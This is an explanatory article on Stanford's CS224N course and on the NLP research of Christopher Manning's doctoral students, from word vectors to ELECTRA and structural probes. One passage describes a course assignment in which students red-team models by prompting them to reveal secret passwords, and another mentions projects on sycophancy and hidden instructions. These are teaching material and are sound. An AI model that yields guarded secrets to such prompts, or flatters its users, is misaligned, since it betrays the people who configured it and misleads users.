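# Christopher Manning's course CS224N and the work of his doctoral students

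## What is CS224N, and how did it reach students outside Stanford?

CS224N is Stanford University's course on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse, understand and produce human language. Translation programs, search engines and chatbots all use NLP. Christopher Manning taught the course nearly every year from 2000 to 2024, while the field changed almost completely, from counting words in large collections of text to training neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Stanford has put the lectures from five of those years online for free.

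Manning came to computing from linguistics. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1994, taught at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Sydney, and returned to Stanford in 1999. He founded the Stanford NLP Group there and directed the Stanford AI Lab from 2018 to 2025. One of his early books is about ergativity, a pattern in which a language treats the subject of "she slept" like the object of "he saw her". Another, a 1999 textbook on statistical NLP written with Hinrich Schütze, supplied most of the course's readings in its first years. On the Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning* page, which he last revised in June 2026, he writes that he is not taking on new students.

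### Language models and word vectors

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word or word piece. In *History of Natural Language Processing*, a guest lecture to the CS224N class of 2026, Manning traces the idea to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov worked out how often vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Claude Shannon extended the method to words in 1948. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM named these systems language models in 1975 and used them for speech recognition, spelling correction and translation.

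For example, if someone types "versatile acress whose", a spelling corrector has to choose between "actress" and "across". It can do this without grammar or a dictionary, using counts of how often each word follows each other word in a large amount of text. The probability of "actress" after "versatile" is 0.0019, and that of "whose" after "actress" is 0.0043. For "across", the two probabilities are 0.000092 and 0.000026. Multiplying each pair makes "actress" about 3,400 times more probable.

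Manning told the class that for decades researchers did not see language modeling as a way to achieve artificial intelligence, which they thought would need models of memory, planning and abstract reasoning. The main change was scale, along with networks flexible enough to use it. In 2000 Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues trained the first neural language model on 32 million words and punctuation marks. GPT and BERT, both from 2018, learned from about 3.3 billion, and since 2020 developers have trained models on more than a trillion.

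A neural network works on numbers, so it needs a numerical form for each word. The crudest form is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Yang (2026) illustrates the problem with this form in *Word Vectors*. Someone who searches for "Seattle motel" would also like to see pages about Seattle hotels, but the lists for "motel" and "hotel" don't show that the words are related. Their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero, as it is for any two different words.

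A word vector solves this problem. It is a much shorter list, usually of 25 to 1,000 numbers, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The dot product of the eight-number vectors that Yang prints for "banking" and "monetary" is about 1.03.

The learning procedure that the course teaches first is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. The program moves through a text one word at a time. At each position it takes the central word c and tries to predict each nearby word o. Every word has two vectors, v for when it stands in the centre and u for when it stands nearby, and the predicted probability is

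P(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c)

The dot product on top measures how well the two words go together. The exponential makes the result positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the real neighbours more probable. Over many passes, words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. With 500,000 words in the vocabulary, the sum is slow to compute, so the standard version replaces it with the easier task of telling a real pair of neighbours from a handful of random pairs. GloVe, which Manning published with Jeffrey Pennington and Richard Socher in 2014, gets its vectors from a table of how often words occur near each other.

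### From counting to neural networks

The early course was taught during what Manning calls the statistical period, from 1993 to 2012. Researchers had set aside the goal of full language understanding for more modest tasks they could score. Stanford's *Course Syllabus* (2002) opens with corpora, which are large bodies of text, and how to count things in them. Students then sorted documents by topic and worked out which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence used. They also built n-gram language models, which predict a word from the few words before it. These models give zero probability to any sequence missing from their training text, so the class studied "smoothing", a set of methods that reserve some probability for unseen sequences.

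The course spent about two of its ten weeks on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. An ordinary English sentence usually has many possible structures. A probabilistic grammar assigns a probability to each of its rules so that a program can pick the most likely structure. Later lectures covered how to translate sentences into logical formulas, and the course ended with machine translation. The syllabus does not mention neural networks.

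The description had changed little by the autumn of 2015. Stanford's *Welcome to CS224N!* (2015) still listed "large corpora, statistical models for acquisition, disambiguation, and parsing", with Manning as instructor and his doctoral student Danqi Chen as one of seven teaching assistants. Richard Socher, who had finished his doctorate with Manning, taught the newer methods in a separate course, CS224d, in the springs of 2015 and 2016. It covered deep learning for NLP, which means training neural networks with many layers to process language. According to Stanford (2016), students would build networks that learn a task from end to end, without the hand-designed features that older systems needed for each new problem.

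In May 2016 Stanford announced that it would merge CS224N with Socher's course, CS224d. Manning and Socher taught the combined course in Winter 2017 under the number CS224N. Stanford (2017) said the course would cover the range of language problems from CS224N, mainly using the techniques of CS224d. Its public description repeats Socher's description of CS224d nearly word for word. The merger therefore largely replaced CS224N's earlier methods with those of CS224d.

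Two years later the course moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, another software library for building neural networks, according to Stanford's course page for Winter 2019. Abigail See, then one of Manning's doctoral students, was head teaching assistant and co-instructor. The default final project that year was to build a question-answering system that could find the answer in a given passage or recognise that the passage did not contain one.

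By 2024 the middle of the course had shifted to large language models. Students learned about the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most such models use. It relies on attention, a step in which the network weighs parts of its input by their relevance to what it is computing. One lecture then covered pretraining, the initial, general training on large amounts of text, and another covered post-training, which makes the resulting model follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Demand was high enough that Stanford ran the course twice that academic year. Yang and Hashimoto taught the winter class (Yang and Hashimoto, 2024, *Introduction and Word Vectors*), and Manning taught the spring one (Manning, 2024, *Introduction and Word Vectors*).

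Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto taught the course in 2025 instead of Manning, as the opening slides of *Introduction and Word Vectors* (Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) confirm, but his material stayed in use. Stanford's Winter 2024 page credits him with all the slides "unless otherwise specified", and the plan for the first lecture of 2025 matches his from spring 2024, including the exclamation mark after "astounding".

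The course changed more in Winter 2026, when Yang and Yejin Choi taught it. They gave most of the first session, *Introduction and the History of NLP*, to Manning, whom their slides introduce as "the creator of CS224N". Transformers moved to the fifth lecture, from the eighth in Spring 2024. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and were the standard tool before the Transformer, were reduced to part of one lecture. Machine translation, the problem that started the field, no longer had its own lecture. These cuts made room for agents, multimodal models and two sessions on reasoning.

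### What the students build

The grade weights were the same in Spring 2024 and Winter 2026: 48% for four assignments, 49% for a final project and 3% for participation. But the work changed a good deal. The table is based on the syllabuses and project instructions for the two years.

| | Spring 2024 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third assignment | Handed out with the machine translation lecture | Code a Transformer |
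| Fourth assignment | Handed out with the pretraining lecture | Evaluate language models and try to break them |
| Default final project | A small BERT | A small GPT-2 |
| Tasks for the finished model | Sentiment, paraphrase, similarity of meaning | Sentiment, paraphrase, sonnets |

BERT and GPT-2 are both Transformers, but they were trained on different tasks. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which makes it good at representing an existing sentence. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the earlier ones, so it can generate text. In 2024, students built parts of BERT and used its vectors to classify and compare sentences, according to the project instructions, *CS 224N Default Final Project 2024* (realcwl, 2024). In the 2026 project, students also generate text.

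Stanford's *Default Final Project* handout sets out the steps. Students receive a skeleton of the small GPT-2, which stacks 12 identical layers and reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and they write the missing code. The central piece is attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with every key, divides by the square root of their dimension d, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. GPT-2 also needs a mask that pushes the weight on later tokens to roughly zero. Without it, the network could copy the next word during training instead of learning to predict it.

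Students do not pretrain the model, which would cost far too much. They load OpenAI's published weights into their own code and train further on small data sets. For the poetry task they have 143 of Shakespeare's sonnets to train on. The model then gets the first three lines of each of 12 others and has to finish them, and a program scores the overlap of short character sequences with the original. That rewards resemblance to Shakespeare more than it rewards good verse, and the handout accordingly asks students to analyse some of the output themselves. (ChatGPT wrote the handout's own account of GPT's history, as the course staff disclose at the end of it.)

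By then, students in the 2026 class have coded a Transformer "(almost) from scratch" and started training it on a laptop for the third assignment, Stanford's *Self-Attention and Transformers* (2026).

The fourth assignment, Stanford's *LLM Evals* (2026), teaches students to measure how well models perform and sometimes to doubt the measurements. Students run two unnamed models on 100 school mathematics problems and try to raise one model's score by rewording the prompt. They then have a third model judge which of two others gives better answers to 30 typical chatbot requests. They check five of its verdicts by hand, plot the lengths of the answers it preferred and rejected, and say whether they still trust it. The last part is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Three models each have a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Students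 must extract all three passwords, each harder to get than the last, and explain why their prompts worked.

### What the course teaches about safety

According to Stanford's schedule, three of the 19 lectures in Winter 2026 dealt directly with safety. One covered post-training, with readings on learning from human feedback and on direct preference optimization, a later method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Another was Been Kim's guest lecture on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The third, "Social and Broader Impacts of NLP (Risks)", followed two days later. Students also got some practice in the red-teaming exercise, which was worth 12 of the 35 points in an assignment that counted for 14% of the grade, or a little under 5% of the total.

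That is a modest share, and the schedule places post-training right after pretraining, as a stage in building a useful model. The 2024 classes had a similar mix. In the winter, Nicholas Carlini lectured on security and privacy, with readings on how to extract training data from a finished model. In the spring, Adina Williams introduced responsible NLP. Manning (2024) closed that spring's lectures with *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*, and put "The future risks of AI in the world" last on its list of six topics.

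In a small minority of the roughly 130 self-designed projects on Stanford's *Project Awards* page, students tried to reduce sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), defend against instructions hidden in a model's input, or make models safer for children. Far more of the projects are about making models cheaper, more accurate or better at a particular job.

### Who learned from it

On-campus enrolment in Stanford's NLP classes, including CS224N, has grown more than tenfold, according to the Stanford NLP Group's page *An emphasis on education*, though exact yearly numbers are unclear. The page describes a quiet first decade, followed by a boom between 2012 and 2022 and a stronger one since ChatGPT. CS224N's current project list has about 280 projects, each by one to three students, which suggests a class of several hundred.

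Stanford has taught NLP to people outside the university in several ways. In 2012 the Stanford NLP Group offered what it calls the first massive open online course in NLP, on the teaching platform Coursera. This course was separate from CS224N, which still taught statistical methods at the time. Stanford has also released free recordings of the CS224N lectures from Winter 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 and from Spring 2024. It sells a version of the course for working professionals through Stanford Online, and remote professional students could already take the class itself in Winter 2017, with a manager or colleague supervising the midterm.

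Sharing the course with people outside Stanford began with Socher's CS224d, which put its notes, slides and assignments online and ran a Reddit group for outside students. The merged course continued this and added videos, released after a delay for subtitles, copyright checks and compliance with student privacy law. The newest free recordings are Manning's from Spring 2024, so viewers get the BERT-era course, although the 2026 slides and assignments are also online.

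According to Manning's own page, as of June 2026, "hundreds of thousands" of people have watched the course videos. That figure is not enough to show that the videos trained a generation of researchers. A view count does not distinguish people who finished all the lectures from those who left after ten minutes, and it may count one person many times. It also does not separate future researchers from curious programmers, or show whether viewers who became researchers would have learned the same things from a textbook.

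The course staff advise anyone who wants to "actually master the material" to do all the assignments, but they do not grade the work of people who are not enrolled. Outside learners can download the assignments and the project's starter code, but view counts do not show who has done so.

Better evidence would be a survey asking working researchers where they learned the subject, or a count of universities that teach from the CS224N materials. The course's own pages include neither, and their one testimonial comes from an enrolled student. Learners have published their own accounts, including a personal blog called *my nlp journey*. The blogger uses CS224N as the framework for self-study and plans to rewrite its exercises for a different software library. The assignments appeal to the blogger because they are well tested, so when the code fails, the mistake is probably the learner's own. This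 plausibly explains why a free, well-maintained course is useful to someone working alone, but it comes from one person at the start of a study plan, so it can't yet show whether the course helped lead to a research career.

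## What did Socher, Bowman, Luong and Chen contribute as his students?

Manning keeps a public list of the doctorates he has supervised, the Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students’ Dissertations*. It includes 34 theses, from Lynn Berry's at the University of Sydney in 1998 to two at Stanford in June 2025. Six of the students had a co-adviser. Andrew Ng co-advised Richard Socher, who finished in 2014, and Christopher Potts co-advised Sam Bowman, who finished in 2016. No co-adviser is listed for Minh-Thang Luong (2016) or Danqi Chen (2018). All four were working on neural networks before CS224N made them its main subject in 2017.

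### Socher's recursive networks

In 2013 most programs for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) ignored word order. They counted words and weighed the favourable ones against the unfavourable. That works for a long review, but accuracy on single sentences had been stuck at about 80% for several years. Such programs had trouble with phrases like "not good", because counting words doesn't capture how "not" changes the meaning of "good".

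Socher's recursive networks combine words in the order that the grammar suggests. A parser first arranges the sentence as a tree in which every branching joins two parts. In "not very good", for instance, "very" joins "good" before "not" joins the pair. Each word has a vector, and the network computes a vector p for a phrase from the vectors b and c of its two parts:

p = tanh(W[b; c])

Here [b; c] is the two vectors joined end to end, W is a table of learned weights, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Because p is as long as a word vector, the network can use it as an input to the next step, and repeat this until one vector represents the whole sentence. At every step a classifier assigns the vector one of five labels, from very negative to very positive.

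This simple version is limited because, before the squeezing, it can only add up what the two words contribute. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "good" contributes 1 to the sentiment, "terrible" contributes −1 and "not" contributes −0.3. Then "not good" comes to 0.7, which is still positive, and "not terrible" comes to −1.3, which is more negative than "terrible" alone.

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, added a term that multiplies entries of the two vectors together:

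p = tanh([b; c]ᵀ V [b; c] + W[b; c])

V holds one table of weights for each entry of p. If V has learned to subtract the sentiment of whatever follows "not", then "not good" comes to 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3, and "not terrible" comes to −1 − 0.3 + 1 = −0.3. Both are mildly negative, which is about right, since a film that isn't terrible may not be good. The real network used vectors of 25 to 35 numbers and learned all its weights from examples.

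The examples came from a new data set, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher and colleagues took 10,662 excerpts from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and ran Stanford's parser on them, which gave 11,855 sentences containing 215,154 different phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider, seeing the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not sway them. The network could therefore learn from a human rating at every branching of the parse tree, whereas earlier data had only one label per sentence.

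The new network classified sentences as positive or negative with 85.4% accuracy, up from the previous 80%, but much of the improvement came from the data. A simple classifier that counted word pairs reached 83.1% after training on the same treebank, better than the older recursive network's 82.4%. The new network's lead was much wider on negation, although the test was very small. When Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences, the new network correctly changed its classification of 15, and the word-pair classifier did so for 4. On 131 sentences of the form "X but Y", where the two halves differ in sentiment, the new network passed a strict test only 41% of the time, although every other model tested did worse.

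Recursive networks need a parser to supply the tree. Transformers, which take just the sequence of words, have replaced them almost everywhere, including in CS224N's own sentiment projects. Recursive networks still have some niche uses. *Detecting Speculative Language in Biomedical Texts using Recurrent Neural Tensor Networks* (2026), for example, applies Socher's network to hedged wording in biomedical texts. The treebank has lasted better, and the Stanford NLP Group counts it among its most influential data sets. The paper by Socher and colleagues won a 10-Year Test of Time award from the Association for Computational Linguistics.

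### Bowman's inference corpus

Bowman also worked on the meaning of whole sentences, but on a task that involves more logic. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Neural networks were not competitive at this task, partly because the standard hand-labelled datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each.

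The labels were also shakier than they look. Does "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean"? It does if both sentences are about the same boat, and otherwise it doesn't. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, got round this by tying each pair of sentences to one scene. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three other captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these examples:

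- "There are animals outdoors" (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as in any comparable collection. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other people each added a label, which made five with the writer's own. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

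Bowman and colleagues tested several programs on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. The best neural network was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over longer stretches of text. It chose the right label 77.6% of the time, about level with a conventional classifier at 78.2%. Training the LSTM on SNLI first also raised its score on SICK, an older and smaller inference set, from 71.3% with SICK training alone to 80.8%. But all the programs made some crude mistakes, such as inferring that a man bit a dog from a sentence saying that a German shepherd was biting a man in padded arm protection.

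Three years later, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reported a serious flaw in SNLI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, and it picked the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

The clues came from shortcuts workers took when they had to invent sentences quickly. To write a false caption, many added a word like "nobody" or "no", or said someone was sleeping, since sleeping contradicts nearly any activity. For a true caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped details, so these captions were often short. For a caption that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. The example about the dogs probably encouraged some of this, because its true caption uses "animals" and "outdoors" and its possibly true caption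 includes a purpose ("to catch a stick").

Gururangan and colleagues, including Bowman, then retested three leading inference systems. The best scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, but only 72.7% on the pairs that the premise-blind classifier had got wrong. The high scores of the time therefore partly reflected how well a system had learned the habits of hurried writers. The labels were mostly sound, but the mix of sentences was a problem, and deleting the easy pairs could create new giveaways.

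Researchers have since built harder tests. Programs that see only the hypothesis do poorly on the test introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). In its two later rounds, however, RoBERTa, a strong Transformer of the time, did little better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone. Replacing the human writers with a language model doesn't help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses got 88% of GPT-4's pairs right, compared with 72% of SNLI's own.

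### Luong's attention

Luong worked on machine translation. Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to turn the source sentence into a single vector, and another, the decoder, to write the translation from that vector. They translated long sentences less well because a vector of fixed length had to hold the whole sentence.

Attention was already used in neural machine translation when Luong began working on it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a vector for every source word. Before producing each new word, their decoder took a weighted average of those vectors, giving the most weight to the most relevant source words. A small neural network set the weights by comparing each source word's vector with the decoder's previous state. On English-to-French translation, this raised the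 BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8.

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, simplified this design and compared several versions of it. One of their scores replaces the extra network with a single table of learned weights, W. If h is the decoder's current state and s is the encoder's state at some source word, then

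score(h, s) = hᵀ W s

Mathematicians call this form bilinear. Take a decoder state of (1, 0) and two source words with states (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The scores are then dot products: 1×2 + 0×0 = 2 for the first word and 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 for the second. The network turns these scores into weights by taking their exponentials, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum. The weights are about 0.88 for the first word and 0.12 for the second, so the weighted average of the source states is roughly (1.76, 0.12). The network combines this average with the decoder state to predict the next word.

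A different W would change what counts as a match. If W swapped the two entries of a vector, the scores would be 0 and 1, and the second word would get 0.73 of the weight. Training adjusts W so that more weight goes to the words that help the translation.

Luong and colleagues also tried "local" attention, in which the network predicts a position in the source sentence and attends only to that position and the ten words on either side. In addition, they fed each attention result into the next step, so that the decoder had a record of where it had already attended. Together, these changes raised a single English-to-German system from 14.0 to 19.0 BLEU. Combining eight systems and adding a technique for rare words brought the score to 23.0, above the previous best of 21.6. Attention also improved the translation of names, such as Miranda Kerr, which the system without it had turned into "Lucas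 Miranda". From German to English, however, the best result was 24.9, well below the 29.2 that a leading statistical system scored.

The bilinear score did better than the plain dot product in the best local version (19.0 against 18.0) but worse when attention covered the whole sentence (17.3 against 18.6). Luong and colleagues got poor results from a score like Bahdanau's, but they had simplified it and suspected that this was the cause, so their results are weak evidence about the original.

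The Transformer, which replaced recurrent translation systems, uses a closely related score. In the formula for GPT-2 above, the query is one token's vector x times a learned table A, and the key is another token's vector y times a table B. Before the division by √d, their dot product is xᵀAᵀBy, which is Luong's bilinear score with W split into two factors. This similarity alone does not show that the Transformer's designers took the score from Luong. The main difference is in how the two systems use attention. In Luong's system, recurrent networks processed the source and generated the translation, and attention linked the two. The Transformer has no recurrent networks, and the tokens within a text attend to one another in successive layers.

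### Chen's parser

Chen's first well-known result was in dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. She worked on a type of parser that reads from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack. At each step, it either moves the next word onto the stack or links the top two words and removes the dependent one. For "He has good control", it moves "He" and "has" onto the stack and links "He" to "has" as its subject. It then adds "good" and "control", links "good" to "control", and links "control" to "has" as its object.

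The hard part is choosing the right move each time. Older parsers relied on millions of hand-designed clues, such as whether one particular word was on top of the stack while another was next in line. Most of these clues were too rare for a program to learn much about them. Looking them up also took more than 95% of the running time in tests by Chen and Manning (2014), reported in *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks*.

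They replaced the clues with a small neural network. Its inputs are 18 words from set positions around the current point, their parts of speech, and the labels of 12 links already made. Each of these 48 items is a vector of 50 numbers. A layer of 200 units combines the vectors, and the network picks the next move. Each unit cubes its weighted sum because the cube contains products of three inputs. These products let the network respond to combinations of three items without anyone listing them, much as Socher's extra term let two words interact.

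The table gives results on English newspaper text. Accuracy is the share of words that a parser links to the right word.

| Parser | Accuracy | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Manning's network | 92.0% | 1,013 |
| MSTParser | 92.0% | 12 |
| MaltParser | 89.9% | 560 |
| Same left-to-right method with hand-designed clues | 89.7% | 51 |

The parser was thus as accurate as the best existing parser, but faster. Doing the multiplications for the 10,000 most common words in advance sped it up eight to ten times. On Chinese it was faster and slightly more accurate than MSTParser. Stanford released it as free software for English and Chinese, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *Neural Network Dependency Parser* page. Later neural parsers outperformed it, including some from the same group. Timothy Dozat wrote his 2019 thesis there on a method that scores each possible link directly.

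### Chen's work on reading, and DrQA

Chen next worked on reading comprehension. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind had found an easy way to make more than a million test questions. CNN and the Daily Mail print bullet-point summaries with their articles, so the researchers blanked out one name in a bullet point and had programs find it in the article. They replaced all the names with numbered markers to keep programs from using general knowledge to answer.

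In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built two fairly simple systems to find out how much reading the task required. A conventional classifier, which used clues such as how often a name appears, got 67.9% on the CNN questions and beat every neural network in DeepMind's paper. Their own neural network got 73.6% on the CNN questions and 76.6% on the Daily Mail questions. It was a version of one of DeepMind's networks, and the only change that seemed to matter was a switch to Luong's bilinear score.

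They also checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In 54, the article had a sentence that matched the question or paraphrased it, and in 19 more a partial clue was enough. Only 2 required combining several sentences. The other 25 were too ambiguous or hard for a person to answer with confidence, or contained errors from the automatic processing. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best systems had nearly reached the highest performance possible on the test, and that most of its answerable questions could be answered by finding one relevant sentence. With a sample of 100, the share of bad questions could easily be eight points higher or lower, but sampling error is unlikely to account for the finding about single sentences. Gururangan and colleagues later cited this study as an earlier example of finding flaws in a data set.

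These questions came with the right article, which people looking something up don't usually have. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, a system that had to find the article before it could answer. Chen did most of this work at Facebook AI Research, and Manning is not an author, so it is less clearly a product of his supervision than the parser is.

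DrQA works in two stages. First, a retriever that uses no machine learning compares the question with about five million Wikipedia articles and returns the best five. It gives more weight to words that are rare across Wikipedia and also matches pairs of neighbouring words. Then the reader, a recurrent network, goes through the paragraphs of those articles. For each word, it estimates how likely the answer is to start there and how likely it is to end there, again using a bilinear score. DrQA copies out the most probable stretch of text as its answer.

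Chen and colleagues tested the system on SQuAD, a Stanford set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Given the right paragraph, the reader produced the exact answer 69.5% of the time. When the system had to search all of Wikipedia, this fell to 27.1%, or 29.8% with extra training data. Retrieval errors were not the main cause, since one of the retriever's five articles contained the answer for 77.8% of the questions. Even when given the correct article, the system scored only 49.4%, because it was confused by other sentences on the same topic. Many of the questions were also vague without their paragraph.

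Like DrQA, retrieval-augmented generation, now a common way to build chatbots that answer from documents, searches for relevant passages before answering. A language model then writes the answer in its own words, whereas DrQA could only copy text from the passages. Some of these systems also train the search and the answering together, which Chen and colleagues had suggested as a next step. DrQA was an early neural example of this approach, but older question-answering systems, including IBM's, also searched before answering. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) reports that several systems for checking claims against Wikipedia borrowed from DrQA, and that most of them took only the retriever, which was not a neural network.

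## What did See, Clark, Hewitt and Mitchell contribute as his students?

Kevin Clark and Abigail See finished their doctorates with Manning in 2021, and Eric Mitchell and John Hewitt in 2024. The Stanford NLP Group lists no co-adviser for any of them. By then most NLP research started from a pretrained model. Clark found a way to pretrain one with less computation, Hewitt looked for grammar inside such models, and Mitchell worked on post-training. See's best-known work dates from 2017, the year before BERT, and uses the older recurrent networks.

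### See's summariser

Most early programs for summarising news copied whole sentences from the article. By 2016 recurrent networks with attention could compose new sentences, but they got facts wrong, repeated themselves and could not produce words outside a fixed vocabulary. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives the example of an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency and was confident of thwarting criminals. One such network printed a placeholder for his name. It also replaced the uncommon word "thwart" with "destabilize", so in its summary he was confident of destabilising Nigeria's economy.

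Their solution, the pointer-generator, lets the network copy. At each step it computes a probability for every word in a vocabulary of 50,000, and an attention weight a for every word in the article. It also computes a number between 0 and 1, p_gen, which sets the balance between the two:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · Σ a_i

The sum runs over every place i where the word w occurs in the article. Suppose p_gen is 0.2 and "Buhari" occurs twice, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The name is not in the vocabulary, so the first term is zero. The second is (1 − 0.2) × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6, so the network will probably output the name.

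To reduce repetition, the network keeps a running total c of the attention that each article word has received. This total, called "coverage", is an extra input when the network computes where to attend next, and training adds a penalty of Σ min(a_i, c_i), where a_i is the word's current attention. A word with a total of 0.9 that now receives another 0.7 adds 0.7 to the penalty, while a word with no earlier attention adds nothing. The running total did not reduce repetition until See and colleagues added the penalty.

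They trained the system on 287,226 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the source of the reading questions Chen examined. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the human-written one.

| Method | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 31.3 |
| With copying | 36.4 |
| With copying and coverage | 39.5 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.3 |

Adding coverage took only about two hours of extra training and almost eliminated repetition. But the full system's summaries still had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the article's first three sentences. This is partly due to the test, since journalists put the main points first and ROUGE scores don't reflect the quality of a good paraphrase.

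The system also copied more than its designers wanted, reproducing whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries. By the end of training p_gen averaged 0.53, but it fell to 0.17 when the network wrote without a human summary to guide it. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suspected that the network learns to copy so early in training that it gets too little practice at generating. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, found that factual errors also remained and attributed them to attention moving incorrectly between parts of the article.

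See began this work as an intern at Google Brain, where her co-author Peter Liu worked. Other researchers had already mixed copying with generation for short texts, and coverage came from machine translation. See simplified both and made them work together on long articles. Today's language models don't need a separate copying switch, because they build text from word pieces and can spell out any name, but they can still get details wrong in a fluent summary.

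### Clark's ELECTRA

BERT is trained to fill in hidden words. It processes the whole text but learns from only the hidden tokens, which are about 15% of the total. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) changed the task so that the model learns from every token.

Their method uses two networks. A small one, the generator, fills gaps in the text with plausible words, much as BERT does. The main network then reads the completed text and estimates whether each token is the original. If "landed" is hidden in "The pilot landed the plane" and the generator fills in "flew", the main network should mark "flew" as a replacement and the other four words as original. If the generator guesses "landed", that also counts as original. The two networks train together, and afterwards the developers discard the generator and adapt the main network to their task.

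In a text of 500 tokens, BERT therefore learns from about 75 predictions and ELECTRA from 500. The main network needs about the same amount of computation to process the text either way, and the generator, which is a quarter to half its size, adds a moderate amount. A yes-or-no judgement carries less information than the identity of a missing word, so it wasn't obvious that this approach would work better. Clark and colleagues therefore also trained a version of ELECTRA that got feedback on only the 15% of tokens that the generator had filled in. On GLUE, a set of English tests that Bowman helped create, this version scored 82.4, compared with 85.0 for the full ELECTRA and 82.2 for BERT. A version of BERT that had to predict every token, with some replaced by the generator, scored 84.3. Most of the gain came from using all the positions.

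The table compares ELECTRA with BERT and the first GPT. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Training | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small | 14 million | 4 days on 1 GPU | 75.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 14 million | 4 days on 1 GPU | 79.9 |
| GPT | 117 million | 25 days on 8 GPUs | 78.8 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 4 days on 16 TPUs | 82.2 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 110 million | 4 days on 16 TPUs | 85.1 |

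GPT used roughly 30 times as much computation as ELECTRA-Small, though it was at a disadvantage on these tests because it processes text only from left to right. A large ELECTRA scored about the same as RoBERTa (89.0 against 88.9) with less than a quarter of the computation. That comparison is a little less controlled because the two models were trained on similar but not identical data.

Clark and colleagues trace the idea to word2vec's random pairs, but ELECTRA applies it on a far larger scale, with a Transformer and fakes that are much harder to spot. Clark's co-authors were Manning, Quoc Le and Luong, who was by then Le's colleague at Google Brain.

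ELECTRA's main network can classify text but was not built to write it, so it could not become the basis of a chatbot. Its gain in training efficiency doesn't carry over to GPT-style models, since they already learn from every position in the text. The method is mainly useful for models that sort, search or label text.

### Hewitt's probes

BERT learns from plain text, without being shown parse trees. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether its vectors contain such trees anyway. Hewitt's explanation for general readers, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The chef was out of food, so "chef" is one link away from "was" in the dependency tree, while "store" is four links away despite being right next to "was" in the sentence.

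In BERT, the vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. These vectors hold many kinds of information, so the plain distance between two of them need not match the tree. The structural probe looks for a table of weights, B, that picks out the part of the vectors where distance does match:

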